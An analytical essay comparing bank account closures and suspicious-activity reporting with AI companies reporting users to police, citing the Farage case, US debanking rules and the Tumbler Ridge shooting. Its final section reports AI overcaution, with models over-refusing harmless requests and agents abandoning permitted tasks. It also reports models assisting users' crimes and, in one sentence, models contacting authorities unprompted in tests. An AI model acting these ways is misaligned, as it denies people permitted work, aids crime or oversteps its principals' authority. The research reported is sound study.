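Travers Smith (2023), a law firm that NatWest hired to review the case, traced the closure to press reports that Coutts noticed in early 2022 about Farage's comments on the Black Lives Matter movement and his alleged links with Russia. Staff referred him to a reputational risk committee, which decided in November 2022 to drop him. The closure letters gave no reasons because staff had mistakenly used the template for financial crime cases instead of the one that calls for an explanation.

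Farage complained by email on April 19, and a manager phoned him at the end of the month to explain the decision. But Coutts did not log the email as a complaint until August 4, long after the eight weeks that British rules allow for a final response.

On June 29 Farage said on Twitter that a bank, which he did not name, was closing his accounts. NatWest offered him an ordinary account the same day. Its chief executive, Alison Rose, then spoke to a BBC journalist, and the BBC reported that Coutts had decided to close the accounts for commercial reasons.

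Farage also made a data subject access request, which lets people obtain the personal information an organization holds about them. In July Coutts sent him 40 pages, including extracts from the paper staff had written for the committee. The extracts gave the impression that the bank was dropping him because his public statements on subjects such as race and migration did not fit its values.

Farage published the extracts, and Rose apologized for the paper's "deeply inappropriate comments" (Morningstar, *NatWest CEO apologises to Nigel Farage after Coutts closure row*). She resigned after admitting she was the source of the BBC's story (BreakingNews.ie, *Farage and NatWest agree to settle debanking dispute*). Coutts's chief executive, Peter Flavel, resigned the same week. In March 2025 NatWest apologized again and settled with Farage on confidential terms. The bank reportedly agreed to pay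 him damages (Moore, 2025, *Nigel Farage agrees to settle debanking row with NatWest*).

### Why Coutts dropped him

Travers Smith concluded that the closure was "predominantly a commercial decision". Coutts was losing money on Farage and expected to lose more once he paid off his mortgage. The committee also worried about how customers, staff and investors would react to his public statements. But Travers Smith thought it highly probable that Coutts would have kept him if the accounts had been profitable. It found no unlawful discrimination, and no evidence that his support for Brexit or his party affiliations had counted against him. UPI (2023) reported that Farage dismissed the review as a whitewash.

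Travers Smith's detailed findings are less favorable to Coutts than its conclusion. It found that Farage's case went to the committee because of concern about the bank's reputation, and that profitability was not a material factor at that stage. Coutts might therefore have kept an equally unprofitable customer whose opinions had attracted no attention. This is hard to check because, as Travers Smith found in the second part of its review, the bank had no formal guidance on when to drop unprofitable customers.

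Anti-money-laundering checks also helped make the accounts unprofitable by raising the cost of running them, although Coutts did not class the closure as a financial crime case. Coutts classed Farage as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position carries a greater risk of corruption and whom a bank must therefore check more closely. The review found that he should have left that category by May 2022 but would then have counted as a high-risk customer who needed similar checks.

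Farage's data request revealed how much bank staff had written about his opinions. The letters had given no reasons, and his complaint had led to a telephone call but no documents. The 40 pages he received contained what staff had written before the committee met, but not the committee's reasons for its decision. After interviewing witnesses, Travers Smith thought that a neutral reader of the file would overestimate the role of his opinions. Most customers who obtain such a file won't have an independent review to compare it with.

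An AI agent's log could pose the same problem. If an agent refused the restaurant's payment, its log might list many considerations without showing which one caused the refusal.

The second part of the review covered 65 other cases in which Coutts had dropped customers. Travers Smith found no sign that political views played a part in any of them, but it found possible breaches of financial rules in 13. In more than half of the 65, it found serious faults in the exit letter or in the way Coutts told the customer. Travers Smith chose cases to cover many kinds of closure, so these proportions may not apply to all the bank's customers. But they suggest that Coutts explained closures badly much more often than it closed accounts for political reasons.

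### What British and European customers can demand

A British customer who cannot resolve a complaint with the bank can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and consumers or small businesses for free. It can order the bank to pay compensation or take other steps, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. But when Coutts wrote to Farage, the ombudsman's guidance was that banks did not have to explain a closure, though doing so could be helpful. A customer might therefore have to challenge a closure without knowing the bank's reason for it.

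HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require banks to give 90 days' notice and enough detail for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. The notice must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the ombudsman. The rules apply only to contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. For older accounts, the minimum notice remains two months and customers gain no new right to reasons, so the rules would not protect a longstanding customer like Farage.

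A bank does not have to give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it cannot complete its required checks on the customer. If a customer harasses staff, or gave false information that led the bank to accept them, the bank must still give reasons but does not have to give 90 days' notice.

The Treasury first proposed requiring banks to have a reasonable *belief* that serious crime was involved. It lowered the threshold after the industry objected that belief would be too hard to establish, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025).

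Even the lower threshold is stricter than the *Da Silva* test for reporting, so a suspicion strong enough to require a report may be too weak to let the bank close the account without notice. The bank would then have to give 90 days' notice and a reason, leaving out anything that would break the law against tipping off.

Farage might not have learned much more under the new rules. Coutts could have written that his accounts were losing money, which was true, and he would still have needed the data request to learn its other reasons. The Treasury expects the changes to cost banks and other payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It predicts a better experience for customers facing closure, but only a "minor to negligible boost" to economic confidence.

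A bank answering a data request can withhold information if releasing it would be likely to hinder the detection of crime. Only individuals can make these requests, so Dahabshiil could not have used one against Barclays. The requests also reveal only what employees wrote down, and the Farage case gave bankers a reason to write less.

European Union law also limits the harm of a closure by giving people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account, which they can use to receive wages, withdraw cash and pay bills. A bank can close such an account only on certain grounds, such as deliberate use for illegal purposes, and must refuse to open one if doing so would break anti-money-laundering rules. Britain kept a similar system after leaving the EU, under which banks chosen by the Treasury must offer basic accounts to eligible consumers.

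This right is useful because the customer does not have to prove that the previous bank was wrong. If a private bank drops a consumer for being unprofitable, that person can still get paid and pay the rent. But the right does not cover companies, and it is least dependable for people whom banks suspect of crime.

### The American campaign against debanking

Americans have no general right to a bank account, and their contracts usually let the bank close an account for almost any reason. Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, including lawsuits over failing to tell the customer about one. The main law against discrimination in lending covers religion but not political opinion, and it doesn't apply to ordinary accounts.

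In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", which here means denying or limiting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The order told banking regulators to identify banks with policies that encouraged debanking and to remedy past cases, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees bank loans to small companies, went further and told lenders to reinstate customers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

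In April and June 2026, three of the federal banking regulators published final rules that bar them from requiring or encouraging a bank to drop someone over their political, social or religious views, or to drop a lawful business solely because it is politically unpopular and might harm the bank's reputation. But a bank that drops a customer over politics on its own initiative does not break these rules, so the customer cannot use them to get the account back.

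How much the rules will change therefore depends on whether regulators had been causing the closures. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reviewed the policies of the nine largest national banks. It reported in December 2025 that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had restricted lawful industries, including coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and adult entertainment (OCC, 2025). One bank had imposed restrictions because of activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Some banks' policies could also lead them to review individual customers more closely after bad publicity, much as Coutts had done with Farage.

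In these findings, a "restriction" could mean that a bank refused to finance Arctic drilling, or only that a senior employee had to approve a customer. Banks often cited the risk of financial crime to explain their limits on digital assets. Banking Dive pointed out that the preliminary report gave no details of how a particular bank had treated a named customer.

The OCC's final report, published on October 14, 2026, did include specific cases. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes several of them:

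- PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners.
- Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights, as well as a gun rights organization.
- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined to provide commercial services to a conservative retailer. Employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics.
- Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risk to the bank's reputation had changed little.

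The OCC's main finding was that all nine of the largest national banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents but could not determine how common the practice was. Its head, Jonathan Gould, went further and called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers. Some of the report's examples do not prove discrimination. For instance, TD Bank employees raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

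The cases show that political refusals happened and that they affected both liberals and conservatives. The cases are much weaker evidence about who caused the refusals. JPMorgan agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious. But the PNC employee who objected to the media company's owners complained that their views were contrary to the bank's values, a reason unrelated to regulators.

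The OCC accepted that anti-money-laundering rules can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a bank that cites financial crime can also say it must keep the details secret. Even a regulator with access to internal records may find that someone has altered them, as the JPMorgan case shows.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking. It may struggle to do so within its legal powers and without the "novel legal theories" it has promised to avoid, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. Trump sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, in January 2026, alleging that the bank had closed his accounts for political reasons, which JPMorgan denies.

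Critics regard the whole campaign as political partly because the president is suing a bank that his own administration supervises. The administration's June advisory on customers without permission to work also gave banks a reason to close accounts. Bank of America's renewed interest in the prison company suggests that banks adjust to whoever is in power. But a purely partisan investigation would have had little reason to publish Capital One's refusals of abortion rights groups. The OCC's evidence deserves serious attention even from people who distrust the administration's motives.

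### What an American bank may tell the customer

American banks have often cited the secrecy of suspicious activity reports when customers asked why their accounts were closed. On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA and OCC) explained that this secrecy covers less than many banks had assumed. Under their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), a bank must not reveal that a report exists, but it may discuss the facts, transactions and documents behind one.

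The agencies' examples of what a bank may generally do include:

- asking what a payment is for, where the money came from, or who is sending or receiving it;
- requesting documents that help the bank understand the customer's business;
- telling a customer that it has delayed a payment or is closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity;
- explaining that it rejected a deposit because, for instance, it suspected a counterfeit check;
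- warning customers about fraud schemes, including ones they may have joined without knowing it, such as a money mule scheme.

The bank could therefore tell the restaurant owner that three deposits of $9,500 look like an attempt to avoid the cash report, ask for the till receipts, and say that it will close the account if the answer is unconvincing. It could not say that it had reported the owner to FinCEN. A customer who knows the rules might work out that a report probably exists, but the agencies accept this, and it does not make the facts about the transactions secret.

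The statement allows banks to give customers a more useful explanation but does not change the law or require one, although Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, wrote that customers "may now be entitled" to it. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make explanations mandatory. Without such a duty, a cautious bank will probably keep saying little, because that breaks no rule and a careless sentence could reveal that the bank had filed a report.

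### Which remedies correct mistakes

Customers want reasons because they can't dispute a decision they don't understand, and they want someone outside the bank to hear the dispute. Banks want to stay free to choose their customers, since they pay the penalty if a customer turns out to be a money launderer.

Police want secrecy because warning a suspect can ruin an investigation. The September statement adds that disclosure could discourage banks from reporting and endanger the employees who do. Explaining a closure can also teach criminals what to avoid.

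Travers Smith saw no risk of tipping Farage off and no sensitive commercial information to protect, so Coutts had no good reason to leave the explanation out of its letters.

| Remedy | What the customer gets | Can it correct a mistaken closure? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice (UK) | Time to find another bank | No, it only delays the closure |
| Written reasons (UK) | The bank's own explanation | Not alone, but the customer learns what to dispute |
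| Data request (UK and EU) | Internal records about the customer | Not alone, but it may expose an incomplete explanation |
| Ombudsman (UK) | A decision by an outsider | Yes, or it can award compensation |
| Basic account (UK and EU) | A replacement for everyday payments | No, but it limits the harm |
| Joint statement (US) | Whatever the bank chooses to explain | Only if the bank is willing to reconsider |
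| 2026 rules on regulators (US) | Nothing directly | No, though they may prevent some future closures |

In the earlier example, 140 student accounts had payments that looked like a money mule's, but 100 of them were honest and 40 were not. If a British bank closes all 140 immediately, it wrongly closes 100. Giving 90 days' notice without reasons only delays those wrongful closures by three months, and the mules can keep moving money in the meantime.

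Now suppose the bank tells each student what looked wrong and asks for evidence. If 50 of the honest students and 2 of the mules provide convincing evidence, the bank corrects half of its mistakes but also lets two mules keep their accounts. The other 50 honest students still lose theirs, perhaps because they collected the money in a group chat and kept no records.

The new British rules would not require the bank to ask the students about the payments. The pattern of payments probably gives the bank reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, and if so, it does not have to give the students notice or reasons. So the right to an explanation is most secure for customers whom a bank drops because they are unprofitable. A student whom the bank wrongly suspects of laundering has a stronger need to answer the suspicion but may never learn what it was.

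The ombudsman can help with this problem because it can accept some of the bank's evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary. A student could send the receipts from the class trip, and the ombudsman could compare them with evidence the student is not allowed to see. This is slower than asking the student before closing the account, and the student may be without a bank while waiting. American supervisors can also read banks' suspicious activity reports, but they do not generally decide individual customers' disputes.

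## AI companies that report their users: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies also monitor their customers and sometimes report them to the police. But no law in the United States or Canada sets how strong the signs of planned violence must be before a company has to report a user, so each company sets its own standard. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applied its standard to a user who later committed one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history.

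### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the account, whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

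In February 2026 the same person killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the authorities only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name became public, the company found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the first account under its revised criteria if it discovered the account today.

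Software selected the conversations, employees read them, and the company, not ChatGPT, decided whether to call the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for current cases. Reviewers look at a flagged conversation alongside the user's earlier behavior, and they can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. These steps resemble the ones a bank follows between an alert and a report. In tests, some AI models have contacted authorities on their own, which is a separate problem.

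A report in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting. Diab, a Canadian law professor, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and seized guns from the household, though their lawful owner petitioned to get them back. Diab concludes that the people closest to the situation already knew a great deal about the risk. But the same facts could be a reason to report, because an officer who knew about the guns might have taken the conversations more seriously than an OpenAI employee who did not.

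### From a plan to a risk

Under its old test, OpenAI looked for a plan. It can now refer users who have not discussed a target, a means and a time, as long as their conversations point to an imminent and credible risk.

Suppose a student spends weeks telling a chatbot that he wants his classmates dead, but never mentions a weapon or a date. Under the old test, a reviewer could reasonably have decided that he had no plan. Under the new one, the reviewer can refer him based on the overall pattern of his messages. The reviewer still has to judge whether violence is imminent, which is hard without a date.

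A looser test for reporting users should catch more attackers, but it also sends the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 users a year, of whom 50 are planning an attack. The police have time to investigate 500 referrals properly and can't tell in advance which ones are serious.

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Users the company refers | 500 | 4,000 |
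| Attackers among them | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless people among them | 480 | 3,960 |
| Attackers the police find in 500 investigations | 20 | about 5 |

The looser test flags another 20 attackers and 3,480 harmless people, or 174 harmless people for each attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting if the police could investigate everyone. But the police have time for only 500 investigations, so they find fewer attackers than under the stricter test.

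O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria over the previous several months, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, the company had a looser test but did not apply it to an account it had already banned. Diab reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured the minister in early March that the company would review past cases under its new criteria.

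### Referrals in the second half of 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI therefore seems to volunteer urgent information far more often than governments ask for it.

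The announcement did not break the referrals down by country or outcome. It also gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI plans to publish a fuller report in 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

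OpenAI is also adding responses that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures affect a harmless novelist much less than a police visit would, but they may push a dangerous user to another chatbot.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company told the police after deciding that the threat was credible. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a "diary".

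She had allegedly named a target and a means, so this was an easier case than the Tumbler Ridge account. But the charge does not show that she would have carried out the attack.

### The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law already requires AI companies to report one kind of content, child sexual abuse material. A company with actual knowledge of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to law enforcement. Companies don't have to search for the material. According to Van Dort, the fine for failing to report can reach $850,000 for a company with at least 100 million monthly users, and it rises with further violations.

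OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports from January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the following quarter. The total does not show how many people were involved. OpenAI said in an earlier child safety report that it may file several reports about the same user or item, and that it also counts follow-up reports.

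A company can report on this scale because the file itself is usually evidence of a crime, whatever the user plans to do next. Software can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already identified. Suppose users upload 100 million images, of which 10,000 are known abuse images. If the software finds 90% of those and wrongly matches one in ten million of the others, it produces 9,000 correct matches and about 10 false ones, so more than 99% of its alerts are correct. In the earlier example, only 4% of the referrals under the strict test concerned real attackers, even after employees had reviewed them.

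Matching fingerprints is like checking names against a sanctions list, but it produces far fewer false matches. Judging a threat is more like deciding whether a restaurant is laundering money, but the company also has to predict what will happen.

Some reports of abuse material require judgment too. A new or AI-generated image has no stored fingerprint to match, and a parent may have photographed a toddler's rash for a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another detection tool in November 2026, but better detection can't settle every question about context.

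*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) compares the duty to report with the Bank Secrecy Act and warns that companies may stop monitoring users if they only have to report what they find. Meta reports abuse images on public Facebook feeds but cannot detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages. An AI company could similarly let its model run on the user's device, where the company would not see the conversations.

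Banking law partly avoids this problem by requiring banks to monitor their customers. Congress would find it harder to make AI companies monitor their users. American courts have upheld the duty to report child abuse material partly because companies don't have to search for it. If the government required them to search, a court might treat the searches as the government's own, which the Fourth Amendment restricts.

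### Canada's bill and other proposals

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced an online safety bill that would not require companies to report threats. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would instead require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when companies "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Chatbot companies would have to tell the commission how many such reports they had made and what criteria, if any, they used. Services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

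The bill's guidelines would apply when content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the risk need not be imminent. A Canadian bank must report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, but a company reporting under the bill would only need grounds to suspect a *risk* of one. Read literally, that could cover a violent short story if the reviewer had some reason to think it might be a plan. The commission could set a narrower test in its guidelines.

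| Rule | What triggers a report | Is reporting mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | No, this was company policy |
| OpenAI's revised test | An imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means and time | No, this is company policy |
| US emergency disclosure law | A good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | No, but the law allows it |
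| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No, but guidelines would say when companies should report |
| US child abuse reporting law | Actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material | Yes |

Bill C-34 would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that this service could be the police. The bill does not rule that out, but it only requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, so the user could decide whether to contact it.

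In early November a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on the bill, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). A Conservative member of Parliament, citing government estimates, said the new regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance. Even if Parliament passed the bill at the start of 2027, companies might not have guidelines on reporting to police until 2028.

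On September 29, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If ChatGPT did coach the shooter, a duty to report would address only part of the problem. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*).

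Van Dort wants American lawmakers to go further and require companies to report serious threats to a tip line. A panel of experts would then decide whether to tell the police. She cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when content suggests a serious threat to life or safety. But the act was written mainly for content that users post or share, and chatbot conversations do not fit that description neatly.

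### Which arguments have support from banking

At present, one AI company may report a conversation that another would ignore. Supporters of a statutory threshold want companies to treat similar threats alike, but banking suggests that a common legal test helps less than they might hope. British banks all work under the same test of suspicion, yet about 15% of the requests for consent that the Law Commission examined did not meet it. A law could still stop a company from setting a much higher threshold than its competitors.

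A statute could also give AI companies more legal protection when they report users. American law already lets companies disclose conversations in an emergency if they act in good faith, but an employee may be unsure whether a vague threat counts as an emergency. Banks have broader protection when they report customers. This removes one reason to stay silent, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate.

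The argument about missed warnings has some support, because reports can alert investigators to crimes they did not know about. Some of the IRS's criminal investigations began with a report from a bank or other business. But TD Bank had a duty to report and still left much of David's activity out of its reports. A duty to report works only if companies pay for enough reviewers and someone checks that the companies are doing what the duty requires.

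The strongest evidence from banking supports the warning that companies would report too much. Diab expects a legal duty to produce large numbers of ambiguous referrals, because companies would want to avoid liability. Banks already report defensively to avoid penalties. Even voluntary guidelines may lead to too much reporting, because chatbot companies could come to treat Canadian guidelines on when they "should" notify the police as a duty, as banks did with FinCEN's 90-day suggestion.

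Too many reports would probably do more harm here than in banking, because a threat of violence may need an answer the same day.

The banking example of the student's class trip also shows why missing context matters. An AI company usually has less information about a user than a bank has about a customer. Diab notes that professional threat assessors consider psychiatric history, criminal records and access to weapons, and still find the task hard. Users also ask chatbots for help with crime novels and video games.

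Van Dort's panel of experts would be better at reading conversations, but Diab objects that it would still see only fragments of language. Giving the panel access to police and medical records would fill in some of the missing context, but it would also let officials combine those records with the private conversations of many harmless people.

There is less evidence on privacy. The US government has used bank records for new purposes, including immigration enforcement, and could do the same with reports about chatbot users. De Mello Barreto notes that the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules in 1974, but thinks that because AI conversations can reveal intimate thoughts, courts might protect them more strongly. The Department of Justice Canada's statement *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional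 rights the bill may affect.

Banking offers almost no evidence on whether reporting discourages speech. Diab predicts that people will stop discussing difficult emotions with chatbots if they fear a police report, but he gives no figures. This is plausible and matters for safety as well as privacy, because a person who stops telling a chatbot about violent thoughts misses its suggestions of where to get help.

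A mistaken report to the police can also do more immediate damage than a bank's mistaken report, because it can bring officers to someone's door. OpenAI has raised this concern, and Van Dort accepts that such a visit can escalate into serious harm.

These drawbacks are a reason to limit the duty to clear threats. Van Dort argues that a law would at least make companies report those, though she concedes that it might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's employees did not think they had found a clear threat in June 2025, so a duty narrow enough to avoid a flood of reports might not have covered the account that prompted the debate.

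## AI models that help too readily, refuse too readily or report on their own

OpenAI's employees saw the Tumbler Ridge conversations only after ChatGPT had replied to the user. The model is the first to respond to a suspicious request, usually within seconds. It can help, refuse or ask a question, and an agent with an email account can also write to the police. Researchers have tested how often models help with crimes, refuse harmless requests and report people on their own initiative.

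### Helping users who describe their own crimes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, studied complicit facilitation, their term for help from a model that enables a user's illegal request. They started with criminal judgments from Chinese and American courts. A language model rewrote the facts of each case in the first person, as the offender might tell them to a chatbot, and added a request for help taken from a list of 50 illicit intents that legal experts had compiled. Some requests were about committing the crime, such as preparing tools for it, and others were about escaping blame afterwards, such as pretending that the victim had consented. The 5,747 requests covered 269 kinds of offense.

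The researchers gave these requests to ten models. GPT-4o, one of the ten, then graded every answer, and a check against human raters put its accuracy above 96%. Six of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Helped, Chinese cases | Helped, US cases | Gave a warning and a lawful alternative, US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 17% | 15% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 33% | 60% |
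| o3-mini | 40% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 43% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 47% | 56% |
| Magistral | 85% | 75% | 17% |

GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, helped with nearly half of the requests in both countries. Llama-3.1 helped least often, but mostly just said it couldn't help. Some models gave a warning and helped anyway. Mistral-3.1 helped with 67% of the Chinese requests and gave a warning and a lawful alternative in 58%, so at least about a quarter of its answers did both.

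The type of crime made a large difference. On average, the models helped with more than half of the requests about harboring an offender and more than 40% of those about drugs, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling. They were more careful about violent crimes and, in the Chinese cases, about crimes that carried long sentences. Wang and colleagues suspect the models learned this caution from news reports and other sources that concentrate on sensational crimes. Drug dealing and smuggling, which the models often helped with, produce the kind of money that banks look out for.

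The researchers added phrases such as "As an elderly person" to the same requests to test whether the user's identity mattered. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o was about four to seven percentage points more likely to help elderly people than young adults. In the US cases, it was about three to seven points more likely to help non-White users than White ones. Models also gave more help to nonreligious people and people in low-prestige jobs. Differences between men and women were not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 helped more often when its written reasoning portrayed the user's group as less warm or less competent. These gaps are small compared with those between models, but criminals could exploit them by lying about who they are.

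More safety training did not reliably help. The researchers trained two small models on public collections of safe answers. One common method made the models more likely to assist with crimes, and another produced only modest improvements. These results are weak evidence about large developers' training, because those developers have their own data and methods.

The users in this study describe their crimes openly. A bank employee who heard the same account would know about the crime, not just suspect it. Real criminals usually say less, so the results don't show how a model would handle the restaurant's three deposits of $9,500. A model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score, because the study included no harmless requests. All ten models tested are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer ones.

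### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model refuses. Researchers usually test the model on harmful requests as well, since a model that answered everything would get a perfect over-refusal score.

XSTest, published in 2023, was an early test of whether models refuse harmless requests, with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench, published in 2024, used about 80,000 harmless prompts written with help from language models. It found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

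Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has more recent figures. Anthropic tested several models on harmful and harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It ran each test twice, once without added instructions and once with the safety instructions used in Anthropic's chat app.

| Model | Setting | Refused harmless requests | Helped with harmful requests |
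|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | No added instructions | 0% | 5.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | Chat app | 0.34% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | No added instructions | 0.09% | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Chat app | 0.47% | 1.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | No added instructions | 0.59% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | Chat app | 1.54% | 0.8% |

The chat app's instructions reduced harmful help from every model but increased over-refusal. This trade-off isn't fixed, though, since in the chat app Fable 5.1 gave less harmful help and over-refused less than the other two models.

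Suppose people send Fable 5.1 a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1% are harmful. The added instructions would stop it from helping with about 486 of the 10,000 harmful requests and make it refuse about 3,366 of the 990,000 harmless ones. That is about seven harmless requests refused for each harmful answer prevented. Most people would accept that ratio if the harmful answers were about weapons, but perhaps not if they were about buying cannabis.

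Anthropic graded answers to the harmful requests strictly. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely, which some public health workers would also do. The graders counted such answers as harmful because of the practical detail.

These figures also leave out classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block the model's answer. Outside testers found that the classifiers on the previous version, Fable 5, were far more restrictive than the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This resembles a bank refusing a whole category of customers, but is milder because an older model can often answer instead. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms but still block some harmless uses "out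 of an abundance of caution". Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Agents that stop too soon

An agent's mistakes are harder to classify, because the evidence that a task is forbidden may appear only halfway through. For example, an agent may begin tidying up a shared folder, which seems routine, and then find a court order to preserve one of the files. A company's privacy policy may also require a task that looks alarming, such as deleting 500 customer records at a manager's request.

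*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 sets of tasks. Each set contains four versions of a similar job: one that is plainly harmless, one that is plainly harmful, one that looks risky but is allowed, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Caution probably explains much of the low completion rates, though agents also failed some tasks because they were too hard. The open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2% but failed to block about a third of the forbidden tasks.

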